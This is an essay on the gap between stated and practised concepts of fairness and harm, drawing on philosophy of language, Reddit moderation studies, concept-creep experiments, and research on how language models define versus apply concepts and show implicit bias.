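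Ball also concludes that the manifest and operative "concepts" are rival analyses of a single concept. Someone may believe that a democracy must give all its citizens equal access to the polls, yet call a country a democracy while knowing that it keeps some voters away. If she had two concepts, her judgements would not conflict and she could keep both. But she will feel a contradiction, and it would be irrational to leave it unresolved. Ball's view seems right about many cases, including the employer's. If someone showed the employer that he had called two unequal wages for the same job fair, he would probably feel that he had to explain himself.

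A shared word can get its meaning by stipulation, for example when somebody declares that a certain rod is one metre long. Ball thinks the stipulation can come after people have started using the word and still fix what they meant by it earlier. On this view, if people argue about marriage and come to accept, on reasonable grounds, that two men can marry, their acceptance helps make it true that "marry" allowed for this all along. That would vindicate those who say "I used to think two women couldn't marry, but I was wrong". If the word's meaning had depended only on how they used it at the time, they would have had nothing to be wrong about.

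The theory offers little while a dispute is unresolved. Ball admits that it makes no definite prediction about disputes that never end, and people have been arguing about fairness since at least Plato. A consensus may also be a bad one. Ball allows for this by favouring the views of people in a better position to judge, but this raises the question of what they are in a better position to judge. "The meaning of the word" can't be the whole answer if their verdict determines that meaning. His argument shows that someone can revise the accepted account of fairness without changing the subject, but it doesn't show what "fair" means in an instruction that somebody gives today.

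Haslanger has become more cautious. In "Going On, Not in the Same Way", another chapter in the collection by Burgess and colleagues, she says she isn't convinced that "marriage" always covered same-sex marriages, and she says it doesn't matter whether it did. She treats the content of a concept as a way of dividing up possibilities. The concept of a family divides possible domestic arrangements into those that are families and those that are not. William III of England could not have imagined a nuclear war, but it would have fallen under his concept of war. But changing the division looks like replacing one concept with another.

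To avoid this problem, Haslanger suggests that some concepts get their identity from the role they play in people's lives, not from their content. She imagines a man called Albert, for whom a family consists of a married man and woman and the wife's biological children. If everyone in his community agrees, that is the content of "family" there. A same-sex couple who ask to count as a family want the concept to keep organising domestic life, but with them included. Because its role stays the same, she says, they have improved the concept rather than replaced it. She doesn't claim that all concepts work like this.

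People use "fair" to settle who gets what, and who has to put up with what, in terms they can defend to one another. The word could keep that role even if many of the arrangements that count as fair changed. On this view, people could come to use "fair" for the target concept without changing the subject, even if the word doesn't already mean that.

Haslanger's view makes it hard to say that people used to be wrong. She says both that the content of "rape" has changed and that people were wrong about rape when they did not count a husband forcing sex on his wife. But if the old content left such cases out, people who denied that they were rape said something true. Their mistake must then have been to use the word with that content, which is a serious failing but not a false belief. Ball can simply say that they believed something false.

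### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's story to test whether practice fixes the meaning of moral words. They were arguing against philosophers such as Richard Boyd, who held that moral words refer to whatever properties regulate our use of them. Suppose that on Earth the use of "wrong" mostly tracks which acts have bad consequences. On Moral Twin Earth people also have a word "wrong". They blame one another for doing what they call wrong, feel guilty when they do it themselves, and mostly try to avoid it. But their use of the word tracks breaches of certain duties, whatever the consequences.

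Now an Earthling says that it isn't wrong to lie to save a friend, and a Twin Earthling says that it is. If "wrong" worked like "water", they would be talking about different things and both could be right. A visitor from Earth who learns that "water" on Twin Earth refers to XYZ doesn't disagree with the locals, because they use the word for something else. But the two speakers do seem to disagree about lying, in a way that explaining what each means by "wrong" wouldn't settle.

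The same thing happens with "fair". Imagine that one community calls a division fair when it follows need, and another when it follows contribution. A traveller from each must decide how to share a loaf between a hungry child and the baker who made it. One says that it is only fair for the child to have it, and the other says that this would be grossly unfair to the baker. It would be odd to say that they disagree only about what the word "fair" means.

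An externalist can reply that our intuitions about an imaginary language may be unreliable, even if we judge our own language well. This reply is weakened by how closely the imaginary case resembles real ones. Some firms pay by seniority and others by results, and when their employees argue about which is fair, they don't seem to be talking past each other.

A second reply is that people can disagree without contradicting each other. If I say "I like Steve" and you say "No, you're wrong. I hate him", we have a real conflict, although both sentences may be true. The travellers may likewise mean different things by "fair" and still conflict about what to do with the loaf, or about which concept to use. Ball takes the Steve example from defenders of the view that revision changes the subject, and he accepts that such conflicts exist. His objection is the same as in the marriage case. When the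 baker's advocate cites the early start, the child's advocate feels she has to show that it matters less than hunger. If each were only reporting what falls under a private concept, she could agree about the early start without having to weigh it against hunger.

A third reply is that perhaps both communities have picked out examples of the same objective type, and at least one of them is tracking it badly. The travellers would then mean the same thing, and one of them would be mistaken. This saves externalism only if such a type exists, and in Horgan and Timmons's story each community can track something with plenty of unity of its own. The reply also gives up the idea that a community's settled practice fixes what its words mean, since that practice may be entirely mistaken.

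Haslanger's idea about roles suggests a fourth description of the scene. The two words play the same role in the two communities, so it is natural to translate one as the other, and the travellers are arguing about how to fill that role from now on. I find this description the most realistic, though it too makes the meaning of "fair" depend on more than the verdicts people in each place happen to give.

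Anyone who thinks local practice alone fixes the meaning of value words therefore has to say either that the intuition is unreliable or that people can disagree without sharing a meaning. Neither claim explains the travellers' argument very well. That is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to doubt that "be fair" just means "do what people around here call fair". The same doubt doesn't arise for words such as "tardy", because nobody feels that two schools with different bells have a deep disagreement.

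### Do a model's words mean what ours do?

The speakers discussed so far have been people. A language model that learned only from text has never been underpaid or shared a loaf of bread, so one might think the word "fair" means nothing when the model outputs it.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this is too hasty. They compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants wandering through the sand at a picnic happen to trace it. In the other, a student called Luke texts it after reading it in a very short and inaccurate article. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's sentence is about Peano, and it is false because Gödel proved the result. Luke's word refers to Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true only of Gödel, because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

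A model that learns from the same article picks up the name in a similar way. Each word in its training data has a history of people using it to talk about things, and the word may keep its reference even if the model has no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen say the crucial question is whether a model belongs to our linguistic community, and they have no decisive argument that it does. They also distinguish whether the model's *words* refer from whether the *model* refers to anything by using them. According to their summary, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defended a similar conclusion in 2021, but thought that the standard externalist theories first needed repair because of their "crippling anthropocentric biases".

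Opponents have focused on intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that "A bat is stuck in the window" may be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and that the speaker's intention settles which. Someone who repeats the sentence after overhearing it, without knowing which kind of bat was meant, can borrow the meaning from the original speaker, but they think such cases are rare. The same problem arises for "tall", which has no definite meaning until we know whether the comparison is with five-year-olds or with everyone. If models have no intentions, they conclude, nothing makes their words mean one thing rather than another. They add that the outputs can still seem meaningful and that people can learn truths from them.

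"Fair" raises both problems. It means different things when applied to hair, weather and wages, and even a fair wage is fair by comparison with somebody else's. The context often helps. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a model's "tall" might take its comparison class from the user's prompt, and the employer's request likewise makes clear that he is asking about pay and comparing it with that of his other staff. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the intermediate position that a model's words could refer even if it never intends to assert or persuade, but that without such intentions it is doubtful whether its sentences have a *determinate* meaning. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models, very simple programs that choose each word based on the few before it, produce meaningful text.

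*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports a narrower claim that Koch made in 2025, that text from a model can inherit reference from the training data, at least for proper names and so-called paradigm terms. "Fair" might belong with them if Haslanger is right, in the earlier dispute, that clear examples can fix the extension of an ethical word. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* also objects that inheritance explains how a model's words connect to what people said before, but not how the model's own internal states could be about anything.

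Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because its training text comes from so many, and that this could make the reference of its words quite indeterminate. If each community's practice fixed what "fair" means there, a model that had read the travellers' newspapers from both places would use "fair" in a way that was indeterminate between need and contribution. But if both communities were using "fair" for the same partly understood thing, the mixture would matter much less.

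Whether the model's own words mean anything matters little for instructions, because a person wrote "be fair", and she belongs to a linguistic community and had intentions when she wrote it. Someone who accepts everything Hattiangadi and Schoubye say can still ask whether the model does what her words require.

Externalism gives no reassurance about that, because it makes reference easy. Luke can refer to Peano while getting him completely wrong. In Putnam's example, most people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they defer to people who can. Suppose a householder tells such a person to cut down the elm, and he sincerely answers that he will cut down the elm. They are both referring to the elm, but he may still cut down the beech.

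A model can be in the same position with "fair". It may tell the employer that a salary is fair, and the sentence may mean exactly what it would mean if he had said it, even though the model has in effect sorted salaries by whether they resemble the ones that job advertisements call "competitive". The sentence would then be false whenever those salaries were unfair. To find out which distinction the model draws, one has to look at which salaries it calls fair, because no theory of meaning will reveal it. In the same way, one would have to watch which tree the man walks up to with his saw.

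## Where do people's stated and practised concepts of fairness and harm differ?

People leave different records of what they mean by fairness when they define it, when they call something unfair, and when they decide whom to pay. The employer who asked a chatbot for fair salaries, for example, has a staff handbook that says fair pay is equal pay for equal work. Over dinner he calls a rival firm unfair because its cleaners are always complaining about their wages. At work he gives rises only to people who threaten to leave. Three people who saw only the handbook, only a transcript of the dinner, and only the payroll would each form a different idea of what he means by fair pay.

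### Definitions, verdicts and decisions

Definitions of a term and arguments about it are mostly evidence of the manifest concept. Codes of conduct are a common example. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 distinct written rules from 5,225 communities on the discussion site Reddit that together account for more than two-thirds of the site's content. But people also argue by citing cases. Somebody who says "That can't be fair, she did twice the work" is applying the word as well as explaining it.

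When people apply a term to a case, in conversation or as paid annotators who label examples for a machine-learning project, they give evidence of their operative concept for talk. But people risk little by what they say. The employer, for example, loses nothing by calling his rival unfair. Decisions about whom to hire, what to pay and which posts to delete give evidence of the operative concept for conduct.

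Decisions are limited evidence of people's concepts because a decision alone doesn't show which concept someone applied. A moderator may delete a comment because she thinks it is harmful, irrelevant or dull. An investigator who treats the deletion as a judgement about harm assumes that the moderator was applying a rule against harm. Even if she was, the investigator must still distinguish her concept of harm from her mistakes in applying it.

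### What text leaves out

A language model's pretraining text contains many definitions of fairness and harm, even more applications of these words, and comparatively few decisions. People write about what is surprising or disputed and leave out what everybody takes for granted, so how often events appear in text doesn't match how often they happen. This mismatch is known as *reporting bias*.

Suppose the firms in a city make 10,000 decisions about pay in a year, and 100 of them lead to a dispute. If people write about half the disputes but only one in a thousand of the other decisions, they will describe 50 disputed decisions and about 10 undisputed ones. Disputed decisions would then be about 83 per cent of those described, though only 1 per cent of those made. A reader could learn from this text how people talk when pay is contested, but not much about the pay they accept without comment,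 which is most of the practice. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, even if internet text were a good sample of how people talk.

When organisations write about their decisions, they tend to give the official reasons. A hiring panel that regularly ignores its written standard will probably still cite it in rejection letters, making its practice look closer to the manifest concept than it is.

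When a Reddit moderator removes a comment, the site replaces the text with a notice. For *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) therefore had to copy comments as people posted them and check a day later which ones moderators had removed. Someone who collected the pages only afterwards would get the surviving comments and any written rules, but not the comments that moderators had found unacceptable.

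### Rules and removals on Reddit

Reddit consists of communities called subreddits, whose moderators are usually members who volunteer. Between May 2016 and March 2017, Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected about 4.6 million removed comments. They discarded automatic warnings, as well as replies that moderators might have removed only because the comment above was gone. They then kept the 2.8 million comments from the 100 English-language subreddits with the most removals.

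For each subreddit, the researchers trained a program to predict which comments its moderators would remove. They then ran all 100 programs on every removed comment to estimate, for instance, what the moderators of a basketball forum would have done with a comment from a science forum. This let them group subreddits whose moderators seemed likely to remove the same things. Three annotators then read samples of the comments for which the programs made the same prediction, and wrote down the norm that each sample seemed to break.

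They found eight norms that applied almost everywhere, including norms against racist and homophobic abuse, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks and criticism of moderators. Another 21 norms were specific to groups of subreddits, and 15 to single subreddits. Most of the norms did not appear in the written rules. Moderators of r/AskReddit, a question-and-answer forum, removed references to history and links to Wikipedia, although no written rule forbade them. Some subreddits removed comments that contained only a thank-you. They identified hostility towards Muslims and immigrants as a distinctive norm violation in only one group, made up of r/videos, r/gifs and r/OldSchoolCool.

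Moderators remove things that their rules don't mention, and they also leave up many comments that break the norms they do enforce. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimated that 6.25 per cent of all Reddit comments in 2016 broke the norms it studied, and that moderators removed one in twenty of these. For 2020 and 2021 its estimate was 4.28 per cent, and in 2020 moderators removed one in ten of the violations. The margins of error for the two shares overlap, so violations may not have become less common. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove politically inflammatory comments and "misogyny/vulgarity".

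That last result and the finding that a norm against misogynistic slurs holds almost everywhere could both be true, although they seem to conflict. They concern different categories, since many vulgar comments are not misogynistic. Even if they concerned identical comments, both could be true, because Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained each program on equal numbers of removed and surviving comments, although surviving comments are far more common on the site.

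Suppose a subreddit receives a million comments, 10,000 of which contain a slur. Its moderators remove 10 per cent of the comments with slurs and 1 per cent of the rest. Slurs then appear in about 9 per cent of the removed comments (1,000 out of 10,900) and 0.9 per cent of those left up (9,000 out of 989,100). In a training set with equal numbers of removed and remaining comments, a comment with a slur is about ten times as likely to be a removed one. A program trained on this set should predict removal for a comment with a slur with about 91 per cent confidence, although moderators leave up 90 per cent of such comments. Norms inferred this way show what moderators single out for removal, but not how much of it they tolerate.

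A low removal rate also doesn't show that moderators find the remaining comments acceptable. Chandrasekharan and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that moderators never see some comments. Moderators who read one comment in ten and removed every violation they read would produce the figure for 2020. Their operative concept of an unacceptable comment could match the norms perfectly, and they would leave violations up only because they lacked the time to read more.

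The removals have other limits as evidence of what moderators think. AutoModerator, a program that subreddits can set up to act on a list of forbidden words, made some of them, and the researchers couldn't separate these from human decisions. They also lacked the conversations around the comments, and their annotators could not identify a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined. A few of the norms they did identify are hard to believe, such as one against "excessive hedging" in a group of 43 subreddits that includes forums for basketball and suicide prevention. I doubt that moderators delete comments for this, and the norm may be a by-product of the method. The norms against slurs and personal attacks are more credible, because at least 96 of the 100 programs agreed on the comments behind them.

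### Judging a feature and judging a violation

On Reddit, the people who write the rules may not be the ones who enforce them, and nobody controls which comments they see. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared stated and practised concepts under controlled conditions. They invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in blocks of flats, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. They gathered 2,000 pictures or comments for each code, and 20 people judged each item in each of two conditions.

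In the *descriptive* condition, people did not see the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted the item as a violation if any answer was yes. In the *normative* condition, people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. The two procedures should give the same result, because an item violates the code if and only if it has at least one of the features.

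People found fewer violations when they judged them directly. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Verdicts on individual items differed significantly for 38 per cent of the meals but only 3.5 per cent of the comments. The differences were generally larger for contentious items, and verdicts differed significantly for 63 per cent of the contentious meals.

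People in the normative condition were also less likely to report that the prohibited features were present, for 11 of the 12 features. They seem to have accepted the code's definition of a violation, rather than making exceptions to it, but to have been more reluctant to call a dog large when that meant the dog was breaking a rule. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm somebody in a way that a wrong description would not. If so, the manifest concept of "large" is the same in both conditions, but the operative concept is narrower when the answer counts against someone.

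The questionnaire may account for part of the difference, because people in the descriptive condition had three chances to say yes. If someone has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly reporting each feature when none is present, she has a 27 per cent chance of reporting at least one. The results for single features suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, but they aren't conclusive, because someone who has just said that a meal is allowed has little reason to then tick "high sugar content". However, the researchers also asked about the features first, on a sample of the items, and found no significant change in the verdicts. They also told people in the descriptive condition what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes would suit an office or school, and a difference from the normative condition remained. The effect is therefore probably real, though its size may depend on how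 the questions are asked.

They then trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's direct verdicts. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it does when 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels are corrupted, or when 50 to 95 per cent of the data is discarded. Because the classifiers were small, these figures don't carry over to current language models. But the mismatch is in the labels, so any system that learns to reproduce the descriptive labels accurately will reproduce the mismatch too.

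Balagopalan and colleagues think the direct verdict is arguably the right thing to predict if the aim is to automate human judgement. A landlord who wrote the code might disagree and call the lenient verdicts errors. Both kinds of label record only what participants said. None of them had to tell a tenant to give up her dog, so these results don't show whether people would be even more lenient if they had to.

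### When harmful things become rare

A concept's boundary can also move over time. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term *concept creep* for the expansion of psychology's concepts of harm and pathology. His proposed examples include abuse, bullying, trauma, addiction, prejudice and mental disorder. A concept can come to include milder cases, as when people start to call a single unkind remark bullying, or new kinds of case, as when they extend the word from the playground to the internet.

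Showing concept creep requires judgements of comparable cases at different times. If the words around "bullying" in a collection of text have become milder over the decades, reporting bias makes that change hard to interpret. If newspapers print fewer stories about beatings and more about insults, "bullying" will appear near milder words even if everyone would still classify every case as before.

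In a laboratory study reported in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board and to approve or reject 240 short proposals. The researchers had used other people's ratings to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical ones. A third of the proposals were unethical at the start, and this share stayed constant for half the students but fell in stages to about 4 per cent for the other half.

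Levari and colleagues found that students who saw fewer unethical proposals became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant described as a remedy for itching, which would make them itch. The same pattern appeared when students judged whether faces were threatening and whether dots were blue rather than purple. With the dots, it persisted even when the researchers told students to be consistent and paid them for it. The students' manifest concept of blue presumably hadn't changed, since they were trying to keep it constant, but the boundary they applied had moved.

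This could affect the labels developers rely on. If filters get better at catching threats before anyone sees them, annotators will see fewer threats and may start to mark rude posts as threatening. The same post would then get different labels in January and June, even though the written instructions hadn't changed. Whether this happens depends on how general the effect is, and the later evidence is mixed.

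In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) used nearly the same design with statements about a person's condition or behaviour. Among 138 students, those who saw fewer clear cases of mental illness became somewhat more likely to count the remaining statements as signs of illness. The effect was small, and the researchers estimated that their experiment had only about a 65 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size.

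Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology experiments, reported in 2024 that it had failed to replicate a related finding. In the original experiment, with 419 women, participants who saw thin bodies more and more often became more likely to call ambiguous bodies overweight. The replication, with 201 women, found a much smaller effect in the same direction, which was not statistically significant. Both experiments showed very few bodies that people found ambiguous, so the replication was not a sensitive test, and Clearer Thinking does not regard it as strong evidence against the effect.

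In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page that invites researchers to repeat the experiments, Lukas Röseler wrote that he had reproduced the first result with the dots from the original data. But a student he supervised, he said, had failed to replicate it with new participants online. He gave no figures, so his comment is weak evidence until somebody publishes a full replication.

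Feedback may explain some of the inconsistency. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked people to pick out abnormal white blood cells, and reduced the share of abnormal cells from 50 to 20 per cent. When participants learned after each answer whether they were right, they became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal as such cells grew rarer, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. Without feedback, this reluctance mostly disappeared, but the category did not clearly widen. Medical experts behaved much like novices. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, likewise found greater reluctance with feedback and only a weak, statistically unreliable widening without it.

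Lyu and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier work that the reluctance is the more robust effect. They find that the widening occurs most reliably when people get no feedback, don't know how common the category is, and have no clear standard to judge by. Annotators who judge harm are often in that position, because nobody can look up whether a remark was harmful. Annotators whose supervisors regularly correct them may instead miss more of the rare cases.

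The effect may also depend on what people are judging. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) note in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that it seems to occur when people judge the size of women's bodies but not men's, which suggests that social expectations play a part. They also trained a tiny neural network on a sequence in which one category became rare, and it came to favour the common category. This isn't surprising, because the network was trained to match the correct labels, which makes it more like a person who gets feedback than like the students on the ethics board.

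### Principles of fairness and actual shares

Nobody in these experiments was asked what was fair, so the results suggest only by analogy that people's stated and practised concepts of fairness differ. A direct test would compare the principle people endorse with the shares they hand out. Suppose Ann packs 30 boxes, Bob packs 10, and they earn £40 together. Equal shares would give them £20 each, while shares in proportion to their work would give Ann £30 and Bob £10. If Ann says she believes in equality but takes £30, she seems to be applying a different principle from the one she states.

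But Ann gains from the division, so she may simply be greedy. She might even agree that the division was unfair, in which case her operative concept of fairness is equality and she acted against it. A bystander with nothing to gain would be a better test. If the bystander also endorses equality and gives Ann £30, greed can't be the reason. However, the bystander may have meant equal pay per box, and then her principle and her practice agree. To show that people's stated and practised concepts differ, an experimenter would have to state the principles as amounts in pounds, use people with no stake in the outcome, and ask them afterwards whether their division was fair.

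The Reddit removals are indirect evidence of how moderators practise fairness. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that most subreddits removed opposing political views about Donald Trump, which were for him in some subreddits and against him in others. A subreddit that promised all sides a fair hearing and moderated this way would clearly show a gap between stated and practised fairness, but the researchers don't report what these subreddits promised. They suggest that moderators may remove such comments because the comments derail discussions, a reason even-handed moderators could share.

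In one of the removed comments that the researchers quote, a user protests about moderation itself. The user asks whether the moderators would have deleted the comment if it had criticised homophobia related to Christianity, and says "i don t think that's fair in the slightest". This is an ordinary use of "fair", based on the idea that like cases should be treated alike. A later collection of Reddit pages would miss uses like this one, because moderators had removed the comments containing them.

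### Whose operative concept?

People may not have a single operative concept of fairness or harm. Some of the variation in how they use such words comes from context. Haket and Daniels (2024), in *BERT's Conceptual Cartography*, studied how British people used 24 words in 1,251 recorded conversations. They used BERT, an earlier language model, to turn each occurrence of a word into a list of numbers that reflects the words around it, and measured how similar the lists were. "Duty" varied most, with five overlapping clusters of use. This shows that people use the word in many settings, but not that they count different things as duties in each. Similarly, "fair" would appear near different words in discussions of "a fair wage" and "a fair trial", but it might still express the same idea of giving people what they are due.

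People also disagree about the same case in the same setting, but many collections of labels don't show this. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that large collections often have only a few labels per item. Even when there are more, developers often keep only the majority verdict. Suppose 12 out of 20 annotators call a comment harmful. The majority verdict is "harmful" whether the comment is a borderline case for all 20 or the 12 have a broader concept of harm than the other 8.

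The annotators' other labels can help to show whether a disagreement is noise or a difference in where people draw the line. Suppose ten comments each split 20 annotators 12 to 8. If everyone shared one concept and each annotator had an independent 60 per cent chance of calling each comment "harmful", the chance that a particular annotator would say "not harmful" all ten times would be 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000. If the same 8 people dissent every time, they are almost certainly drawing the line in a different place or making the same mistake. If they also share beliefs that the other 12 reject, such as beliefs about free speech or how common racism is, their disagreement about harm probably reflects those beliefs, and treating it as noise around one shared concept would be misleading.

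A developer can reduce such disagreement by giving annotators a detailed policy. Balagopalan and colleagues discuss earlier work by Röttger and others, which distinguishes asking annotators for their own beliefs about, say, hate speech from asking them to apply a single prescribed belief. Prescribing a belief should make the labels agree more, but that agreement is no evidence that the annotators started with the same concept. Using different annotators could also change the result. Balagopalan and colleagues expect judgements of violations to vary between groups, cultures, places and times, and they recruited all their participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose workers may vary less than other people do.

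Developers who keep the annotators' disagreement in the data still have to decide whether to remove each comment. If a system removes every comment that at least 4 of the 20 annotators call harmful, it will remove all ten disputed comments and many others. If the threshold is 15, it will leave all ten up. The annotators' labels and concepts of harm are the same in both cases, but the system applies a much broader concept at the lower threshold.

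## Does a language model apply value terms as it defines them?

To find out what a chatbot means by "fair pay", someone can ask it for a definition, then show it pairs of employees, with their jobs and salaries, and ask whether the pay is fair. If the chatbot defines fair pay as equal pay for equal work but consistently approves unequal salaries for the same job, that mismatch would be the model's version of a gap between a manifest and an operative concept. Comparing a model's definitions with its verdicts doesn't require deciding whether it thinks anything.

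A mismatch is harder to interpret. The model may apply a second concept, as the school does with "parent", or it may misapply the concept it defined. The verdict might have been different if the question had been worded slightly differently. Or the question about the cases may have had nothing to do with the defined concept. As with the moderators' log, behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right. But some of these explanations are much easier to test with a model than with people, because an experimenter can ask a model thousands of altered questions.

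### Reciting a definition and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ran the test on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. None is a value term, but their advantage is that experts mostly agree on the right answers. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct.

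After defining a concept correctly, models had to use it. They failed 40 per cent of the time when producing an example that met certain constraints, and equally often when editing a text so that it became or stopped being an example. When classifying examples, they got about 28 per cent wrong, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The reported failure rate for classification is 0.55 because the error rate was doubled so that 1 would mean guessing. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

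Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the villages with false fronts. They argue that people don't fail this way. Someone who can define a haiku can normally recognise one, which is why a short exam can test a student's understanding. Their argument is plausible for haikus but false for social words such as "parent", so a model that defined fairness well and then applied a different concept would be making a mistake that people make too.

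The researchers also tested whether the models had a consistent but unusual understanding of each concept or no settled understanding at all. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, asked it to classify what it had produced. A model with a settled idea of slant rhyme, however odd, should classify its own slant rhymes as slant rhymes. On average, the models contradicted themselves in about 11 per cent of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32 per cent, which suggests that many of its failures came from having no settled understanding of the concept.

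DeepSeek-R1 is a better candidate for having a second concept. It misclassified about 24 per cent of the researchers' examples but contradicted itself on only 2 per cent of the examples it produced itself. The low rate of contradiction could also be because it produced examples that were easy to recognise. And a consistent departure from the textbook definition of a Shakespearean sonnet is still an error, whereas "fair" has no such textbook definition.

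Consistency in one task didn't guarantee consistency in another. In another check, the models answered questions from a standard exam, wrote and answered related questions, and graded their own answers. They also graded slightly wrong answers that they had produced on request, which would expose a model that approved of everything. About 31 per cent of the grades differed from the expected ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which had contradicted themselves most in the earlier check, were among the three best models in this one. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date, but the checks would work on any model.

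### Julia, Ben and the wedding workshop

Research on bias is more directly about fairness, because it compares a principle of equal treatment with what models do. Bai, Wang and colleagues (*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, 2025) first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests, which it passed easily. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to tell which of two people had done something, GPT-4 said so 98 per cent of the time. Earlier work had found that GPT-4 also largely refused to agree with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

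They then adapted a psychological test of people's automatic associations. A model receives a shuffled list of words and writes one of two names, or one of two group labels, after each word. In the preprint, Bai, Wang and colleagues' *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), the score is the share of words assigned to one group that fit that group's stereotype, plus the same share for the other group, minus 1. It is 1 if every assignment fits the stereotype, 0 if there is no association, and −1 if every assignment reverses the stereotype. In one trial, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven it gave to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it gave to "boy" were sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43.

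A second test measured bias in decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop and Ben the management workshop. When it had to match a Black and a white candidate with jobs as a secretary and an executive, it more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial job. The study covered eight models and 21 stereotypes, using about 33,600 prompts. The models' associations were biased for 19 of the stereotypes, and their decisions were also biased for 19, though less strongly.

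The word lists are weak evidence that the models profess one concept of fairness and apply another. A person who detests a stereotype can still say which words go with it, and Bai and colleagues note that a model without any such associations might be unable to detect stereotypes. The models also refused about 20 per cent of the decision prompts but none of the word lists, which suggests that their training against bias had little effect on their responses to the lists.

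The decisions are better evidence, but the bias shows only in the pattern across them. Somebody has to lead each workshop, and there is nothing unfair about Ben leading one on management. A model that checks one decision at a time against a principle of equal treatment could therefore produce the biased pattern without ever finding a violation. If so, the concept of fairness it applies covers single decisions but not the patterns they form.

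GPT-4 was much less biased when the researchers showed it only one person and asked for a yes or no. It said yes to women studying science 91 per cent of the time and to women studying humanities every time. So part of the difference between the standard tests and the workshop decisions comes from asking for a comparison, which the standard tests mostly did not do.

To test whether the associations were connected with the decisions, the researchers put both tasks in one prompt. Each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group by about 2.7. They concede that they designed the decisions to mirror the word lists. GPT-4 may also have made its decisions fit the associations because it had just written them down.

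### Showing the model its own answers

Researchers can test whether a model's biased answers fall under its own concept of bias by asking it to check them. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do this, it largely failed to find any bias. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) built this kind of reflection into its method, so its direct and indirect questions covered the same material. Every model it tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, still showed very little stereotyping when asked directly but a lot in its associations. Because the material was the same, a difference in subject is less likely to explain the gap.

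*Could you be wrong* (2025) reports a different result. When prompted to reconsider its associations, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias. This suggests that it had made a mistake, like a moderator who restores a post after comparing it with the rule, but asking ChatGPT whether it could be wrong also strongly hints that it is. The evidence would be more convincing if ChatGPT left balanced associations unchanged when asked the same question.

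Mistakes can also be exposed by having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, as many recent models can. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reduces implicit bias in some cases but not others. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that modern systems can substantially limit interference from learned associations, but that each model needs its own assessment. Bias that disappears when a model reasons first seems more like a mistake from answering too quickly than a sign of a second concept of fairness.

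Making models larger hasn't by itself removed this bias. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* repeated the word-list test with medical subjects and found an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials. GPT-4o scored 0.45 and DeepSeek's chat model 0.47, while a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 0.22. Bai and colleagues had also found stronger associations in larger models.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment training made models' associations more biased, because the trained models were less likely to represent race when the context was ambiguous. A list that pairs "black" and "white" with "horrible" and "lovely", for example, might be about colours. A model that reads it that way fails to apply its principle about race rather than misapplying it, so neither haste nor a second concept explains the bias very well.

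### Stated values and chosen actions

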